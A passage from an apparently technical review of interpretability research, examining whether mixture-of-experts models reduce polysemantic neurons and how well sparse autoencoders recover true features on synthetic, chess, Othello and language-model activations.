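Shi and colleagues didn't find a direct test of this prediction, but researchers have now examined it in both toy and pre-trained models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a toy mixture in which each expert is a small ReLU bottleneck. They compared an ordinary bottleneck with 100 features and 20 dimensions to models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension. The mixtures represented closer to one feature per dimension, and fewer as the number of experts grew.

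Part of that trend may come from the measure, which weights each expert by its average share of the output and then divides by the number of active experts, even though the shares already add up to 1. The number of active experts was 1 with four experts, 2 with ten and 5 with twenty. This problem does not affect the comparison between the ordinary network and the four-expert model.

The mixtures had less sharing but a higher loss than the ordinary network, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This comparison doesn't quite test the prediction, which concerned models that gain extra neurons, because these mixtures had the same total number of dimensions as the ordinary network and used only some of them at a time. In a second set of experiments, with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of active dimensions fixed and added experts. Features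 again overlapped less, and the sharp boundaries of the earlier phase diagrams became gradual. As in other bottlenecks, the hidden dimensions had no activation function, so neither experiment tested whether neurons become monosemantic.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied the neurons of six ordinary and six mixture-of-experts language models. They used 58 labelled properties as stand-ins for features, such as nouns, subscripts in mathematical formulas, loops in code and words containing a digit. They trained sparse probes that used between 1 and 64 neurons and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For each property, they kept the result from the best layer of each ordinary model and the best expert of each mixture-of-experts model.

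The gap between mixture-of-experts models and ordinary models was largest with a single neuron, where the mixtures often had nearly perfect scores and the ordinary models did clearly worse. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses 8 of 128. These results agree with the prediction, but three features of the design could also have favoured the mixtures.

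The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert have the property being probed, a probe that always predicts yes has an F1 score of 0.95. On balanced data, the same probe would score only 0.67.

Second, choosing the best of many candidates favors those that scored well by chance. The Qwen3 mixture has 6,144 experts to choose from, while the ordinary Qwen3 model has 36 layers. With 5,000 tokens per property, an average expert in the mixture would receive about 310, of which about 80 would be in the test set. Both problems get worse as a model uses a smaller fraction of its experts, so they could produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to routing.

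Third, a successful one-neuron probe shows that the neuron is enough to detect a property, but the neuron could also respond to something else that hardly appears in the test data. Most of the 58 properties are common, whereas the toy models predict that rare features share neurons first.

Herbst and colleagues argue that routing matters more than capacity because OLMoE, a mixture that uses about 1 billion parameters per token, outscored OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses 7 billion. But by the dimensions they list, OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons and OLMo-7B about 350,000, so we would expect the same result if polysemanticity came from a shortage of neurons. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of routing from that of the number of neurons. This doesn't count against the original prediction, which relied on mixtures having more neurons for the same computation. The researchers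 expect some superposition to remain within experts, and possibly between them.

Kong and colleagues (2026), in a study described by Shi and colleagues, changed the number of neurons more directly. They split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On small logic tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, most of all where many features had shared a neuron. It also improved image classifiers. The logic task results suggest that a shortage of neurons contributed to the sharing in those networks, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a large language model.

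### How much each cause contributes

Few of these tests distinguish a shortage of capacity from the other explanations. Compound words could be spread over several neurons because of a shortage or because the features are rotated relative to the neurons. The width of the output head provides no evidence about collisions between features at initialization. A mixture-of-experts model has more neurons, which should reduce both the shortage and the number of collisions, so either could explain less sharing there.

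By one estimate, word form explains at least about 10% of the neurons that researchers call polysemantic in GPT-2. It is the only one of these explanations with such an estimate. According to Shi and colleagues, there is none for rotated features, accidents of training or a shortage of dimensions.

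## Recovering features with a full, a partial and no answer key

A complete list of a layer's feature directions would help a lot in separating these causes, and researchers mostly try to estimate it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). How thoroughly they can check the estimate depends on what they already know about the features. They have a complete answer key for synthetic data, a partial one for a network trained on chess games, and none for a large language model.

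### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a layer's activations h and computes a value for each latent,

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ),

where training sets the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction uᵢ by this value and adds up the results to approximate h:

ĥ = b + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_L u_L.

The number of latents L is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, but only a few latents are active on any one input. In the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimizes the average of

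|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|uᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. Without the factor |uᵢ|, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every uᵢ to compensate.

Apart from the constant b, the decoder has the same form as h = Wf. If the SAE succeeds completely, its directions match the columns of W and its latents equal the feature values. The encoder then does the same job as the second step of the ReLU bottleneck, but it is trained without access to the feature values.

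The penalty also distorts the values. Suppose that one latent already points along the right direction and the feature has value f. Minimizing (f − z)² + λz gives z = f − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a feature of value 1 comes out as 0.9. Partly for this reason, researchers have developed other ways of keeping the latents sparse:

| Architecture | How it differs |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps only the k largest latents on each input |
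| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number per input can vary |
| JumpReLU | Learns a separate threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Requires the first few latents, and then larger and larger groups, to reconstruct the input on their own |
| Matching pursuit | Picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next |

Synthetic data can show whether any of them finds the true directions.

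### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.00625, so about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had the correct settings for this data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. Nobody knows the correct settings for a real model.

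BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the activations contained enough information to determine them. The researchers attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

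A rough calculation shows why wrong directions can reconstruct so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length, and repeating this 20 times leaves about 0.88²⁰, or 8%. A careful search could thus explain about 92% of the variance with 20 latents at a time and no correct directions. An ordinary encoder can't search this carefully, but it has the advantage of trained directions. An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the features.

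Unequal frequencies made the problem harder for TopK. In a second test, the features' probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. They found almost only the most frequent features. Learning these reduces the reconstruction loss most, because with these probabilities the most frequent 23% of the features account for about 90% of all activity.

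The bias towards frequent features is a particular problem when studying polysemantic neurons. In the toy models, rare features are the first to share dimensions, so an SAE may miss the features that get mixed together when a layer has more features than dimensions.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Real features are correlated, and many are special cases of others. These tests left out both properties. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes them in a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and features with the same parent are never active together. Correlations also link features in different trees. Feature frequencies fall with rank, and about 34 features are active at a time.

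The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is presumably true of SAEs for language models. It can't represent every feature separately, so the test mainly measures whether it represents the most frequent ones cleanly.

The researchers tested five architectures, and none recovered the true features perfectly. They treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it and computed its F1 score. The best result, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison is unfair because SAEs are trained without labels, but it shows that the activations contained the information the SAEs missed. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting closed the gap.

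Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed poorly, while matching pursuit reconstructed best and had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its directions and F1 scores got worse. The other architectures explained less. Matching pursuit's step-by-step search resembles the calculation above, in which a long list of random directions can reconstruct almost anything.

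The ranking of architectures is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark and measured the average similarity between each true direction and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka had come first in the study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK and had modified the training of Matryoshka SAEs to keep more latents in use. The two studies also measured recovery differently, so even with a full answer key, it is hard to say which architecture is best without specifying how it is trained and scored.

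Some failures come from the objective rather than from poor training. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* describes a small experiment in which the data had four perpendicular features and the SAE had three latents, of which two could be active at once. The latents started close to true feature directions but rotated away and became mixtures of features as training reduced the reconstruction error. Better optimization would not have prevented this, because mixed latents reconstructed these data more accurately than pure ones could.

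Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an architecture that fails when features really are sparse directions is unlikely to work in a language model, where features may not be sparse directions. The argument is stronger for their benchmark than for the one with 100 dimensions. In their benchmark, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion random features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the figure is about 0.35. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach that only with more than 10⁶⁰ features. An SAE that fails the 100-dimensional benchmark could therefore still work on a real model, although real features are not random directions and related ones may lie much closer together.

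Success on synthetic data is even weaker evidence about real models, because the experimenter builds the data on the assumption that features are sparse directions. Testing that assumption as well requires a network that has learned its own representation.

### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. Neither model was shown a board, but linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from their activations. The games provide a partial answer key. Nobody knows all the features of these models, but "there is a knight on f3" is a plausible one, and a program can check whether it is true of a given position.

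The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes each property of the board, finds the latent that detects it best and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each kind of piece on each square. Board reconstruction uses only latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. It predicts a piece on a square whenever any of these latents is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one. The best results were:

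| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained controls, so they found structure that training had produced. Coverage is above zero even for the untrained networks, partly because a latent that is always active has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p) for a property present in a share p of positions, which is 0.28 for p = 0.16.

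The SAEs reconstructed the board well even though their coverage was only about a half, possibly because several latents together detected pieces that each one often missed. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions and four latents each detect it in a different 25, depending on the surrounding pieces. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 25%, so its F1 score is 0.4, yet together the four latents find the knight every time. The researchers found latents for common configurations of pieces, which would have this effect.

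Coverage alone doesn't show whether such latents are a mistake. The SAE may have split one feature, "knight on f3", into four, or the network may represent configurations, in which case the researchers' list is wrong. The probes don't show which is true either, because a property can be easy to predict even when the network stores the information in another form.

Many latents tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". An answer key that labels pieces as white or black would make a latent for "my knight" look polysemantic, because it responds to white knights on some moves and black knights on others. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's move.

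A partial key can also expose weaknesses in measures that need no key. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, which are the number of active latents and how well the model still predicts moves from the reconstructed activations. But the larger SAEs had better coverage and board reconstruction. Similarly, in the synthetic tests, the quality of the reconstructed activations did not indicate which SAEs had found more features.

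It is less clear how much of this applies to language. Researchers wrote the short list of board properties and may have overlooked some of what the models represent. Board features also seem much less sparse than language features, since a board has many occupied squares at once, while a sentence mentions few of the things a language model can represent. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in some late layers of an Othello model with 128 dimensions, the average number of active latents was close to 128.

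Researchers can also get a partial answer key by building a transformer around a known computation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers for testing circuit-finding methods, but note that it is not directly applicable to SAEs. A known circuit shows which steps a network carries out and where. Scoring an SAE would also require the directions of the features in each layer, including features the circuit doesn't use. Researchers could still use these transformers to test whether a latent corresponds to a known step, even if neurons with several functions carry out that step.

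### Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers have no such list for a large language model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents, meaning those never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which still left almost 12 million in use.

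The researchers checked selected latents by asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a description of each latent fitted the text that activated it, and by changing a latent's value to see whether the output changed accordingly. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

Random directions can also produce coherent top examples, as they did in BERT. Chance is a much weaker explanation when the same latent responds to both text and pictures and changes the output in the expected way. This is good evidence that some latents correspond to something the model uses. But Templeton and colleagues chose these examples for being easy to interpret, and they describe their list as incomplete. The explained variance of 65% doesn't help us judge the other latents, since SAEs trained on synthetic data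 explained about as much without finding the true directions.

The rarer a concept was, the larger the SAE had to be to contain a latent for it, which is one result that does match the synthetic tests. Larger dictionaries should therefore gradually capture more of the rare features, though they can also add less useful latents.

Even a perfect list of features for this layer would not explain why Claude's neurons are polysemantic. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which each of the model's layers adds its output. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, and so it has no neurons. The team chose it partly because it is smaller than the layers that do have neurons, so training takes less compute. Explaining the neurons would require recovering features from one of those layers.

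### Checking the measures

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging an SAE and used the training loss as a rough guide. Researchers have since collected other measures in SAEBench. Chanin tested six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He repeated the measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked them during training and, where possible, compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

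Two of the measures did badly. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing a few latents damages the detector for one category, such as a profession, but not those for similar categories. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with how well the synthetic SAEs recovered the true directions (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents can stop a biased classifier from using, say, a person's gender to predict their profession. At its usual setting, a perfect SAE, which Chanin constructed from the true directions and values, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores also fell during training.

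Sparse probing, applied to latents instead of neurons, did better, as it had in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. Its rank correlation with recovery was about 0.7 to 0.9 for several kinds of property. However, an SAE can get a nearly perfect probing score even when its directions are fairly inaccurate. With 16 latents and a single true feature to detect, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

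In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. Chanin couldn't check this measure against the truth because synthetic features have no meaning that can be put into words. A full answer key therefore can't validate one of the measures that researchers rely on most when they have no key. The same applies to RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others.

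However, he could damage a real SAE for Gemma and see which scores fell. In one version, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. In another, both the encoder and the decoder were random. The RAVEL score here measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged.

| Version | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
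| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder and decoder | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to sparse probing or automated interpretability scores because both depend only on when a latent is active. High scores may show that latents respond to recognisable things, but they provide no evidence that the decoder directions are right. One needs the angles between those directions to distinguish rotated features from crowded ones.

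### Random controls

Korznikov and colleagues tested the measures in a similar way on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained SAEs as usual but kept one part close to, or exactly at, its random starting values. If such an SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score can't show that training found meaningful values for that part. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents. "Causal editing" is a RAVEL score that also counts whether the intended fact changed.

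| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose decoder was kept near its initial values scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The researchers conclude that standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the measures, not passing judgment on SAEs.

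The abstract compares the fully trained SAE with the best control on each measure, but no single control did well on all of them. Most of the close results come from controls with trained encoders. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when the encoder activates a latent, so a random decoder is a weak test of them. The control with a random encoder is more relevant, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and its probing accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing.

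The decoder held near its start is also less random than it sounds. The constraint is that each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value. A direction can meet it and still be

0.8r + 0.6v,

where r is the random start and v is any direction perpendicular to it. If v is almost exactly a true feature direction, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically manage about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that none of their random starts is likely to be within 0.8 of any given true direction, with a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that one is. This means the control can't contain the exact direction, but it can still have learned a good deal about it.

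Their results with tighter constraints also support this. When they required a similarity of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the causal editing score was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.68 respectively, and with a completely fixed decoder it was about 0.56. The first few differences are within the variation between runs, but the drop to 0.56 is larger. Causal editing therefore seems to depend on learned directions in this layer, though it evidently doesn't require accurate ones. In layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the measure hardly distinguished between them.

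The strongest part of the criticism is that a good score doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features, because a dictionary whose directions are mostly random can score about as well as a fully trained one on some of these measures. This also weakens the researchers' inference that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setting. They base it on results from Gemma, where TopK did no better than other architectures relative to its controls. If the measures can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

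### Where trained dictionaries do better

Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Chanin's SAE with a random encoder and decoder scored below the trained one on all six measures. Unlike the controls above, it had no trained parts. It still scored 0.74 on sparse probing, which someone without the comparison might take for a modest success.

Trained dictionaries also did better than one with a random decoder on a task with a partial answer key in a pre-trained language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 has to continue with "Mary". Researchers have traced the circuit that does this and know which properties of the sentence matter, such as the names and their order. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with a frozen random decoder gave markedly worse control of this circuit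 than trained dictionaries. Controlling a circuit requires adding or removing the right directions, which probing and automated interpretability do not test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding terms in formal mathematics, in knowledge graphs and across languages. As a control, it replaced the trained encoder with a random one with the same sparsity and number of latents (131,072). The trained encoder did significantly better than the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random encoder also did worse than the model's original activations in every comparison in the main set.

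A dictionary can beat a random baseline, however, without beating a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports attempts to repair a faulty output by adding directions to the activations. Directions from all 15 dictionaries worked better than a random direction of the same length, but only two dictionaries did better than the difference between two average activations, which can be computed without a dictionary. Results for dictionaries that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 18.4 percentage points, so testing a single dictionary could have led to very different conclusions depending on the seed.

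These results show that SAEs learn something beyond what a large random dictionary provides, but not that the learned directions are the true ones. A latent that mixes two related features could beat a random direction at almost any of these tasks, and if the task involves both features, it might well be more useful than a latent that represents only one.

### Latents that split

Latents often split as an SAE's dictionary grows, so that several specific latents replace a general one. If SAEs were converging on a fixed list of features, a larger dictionary should instead add missing features and leave the existing ones unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split a feature in this way and still score well on the usual evaluations.

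The loss can favour splitting even when the SAE has enough latents for the true features. Suppose that a layer has one feature for dogs, with direction d, and four features for breeds, with directions b₁ to b₄. All five directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A photograph of a dog of breed i produces the activations d + ½bᵢ. Three dictionaries could describe these photographs:

| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents per photograph | Penalty |
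|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for dogs in general | 0.19 | 1 | 1.03λ |
| One latent for dogs and one for each breed | 0 | 2 | 1.5λ |
| One latent for each breed of dog, with direction d + ½bᵢ | 0 | 1 | 1.12λ |

A very small dictionary can hold only the general latent. A larger one can reconstruct the activations exactly, either with the five true features or with four combined latents. The combined latents need less activity, so a sparse autoencoder learns them instead and has no separate latent for the dog feature. In a related failure called absorption, the autoencoder does have a latent for dogs in general, but it does not activate for certain breeds because the latents for those breeds already include the dog direction.

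Splitting can also make a dictionary show overlapping features in a layer that has no superposition. The five true features are perpendicular and each has a capacity of 1, but the four combined latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other and a capacity of 0.34 each. Anyone who took these latents for the true features would conclude that the features interfere heavily.

The answer key clearly shows that this is a mistake. Without it, the four latents might equally be genuine features that the smaller dictionary had failed to separate. The configurations of chess pieces raised the same problem. Retraining the same SAE with different seeds can at least cast doubt on the latents that don't recur. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% did. But a loss that favours combined latents will tend to favour them under every seed, so a latent that recurs may still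 be a combination.

The size of the dictionary can change whether a neuron looks polysemantic. A neuron that responds only to the dog feature would appear to respond to four latents in the split dictionary. People would probably notice that all four involve dogs, but the connection may be less obvious for more abstract features. A dictionary with too few latents can cause the opposite error. If it merges two features that often occur together into one latent, a neuron that responds to both will look monosemantic.
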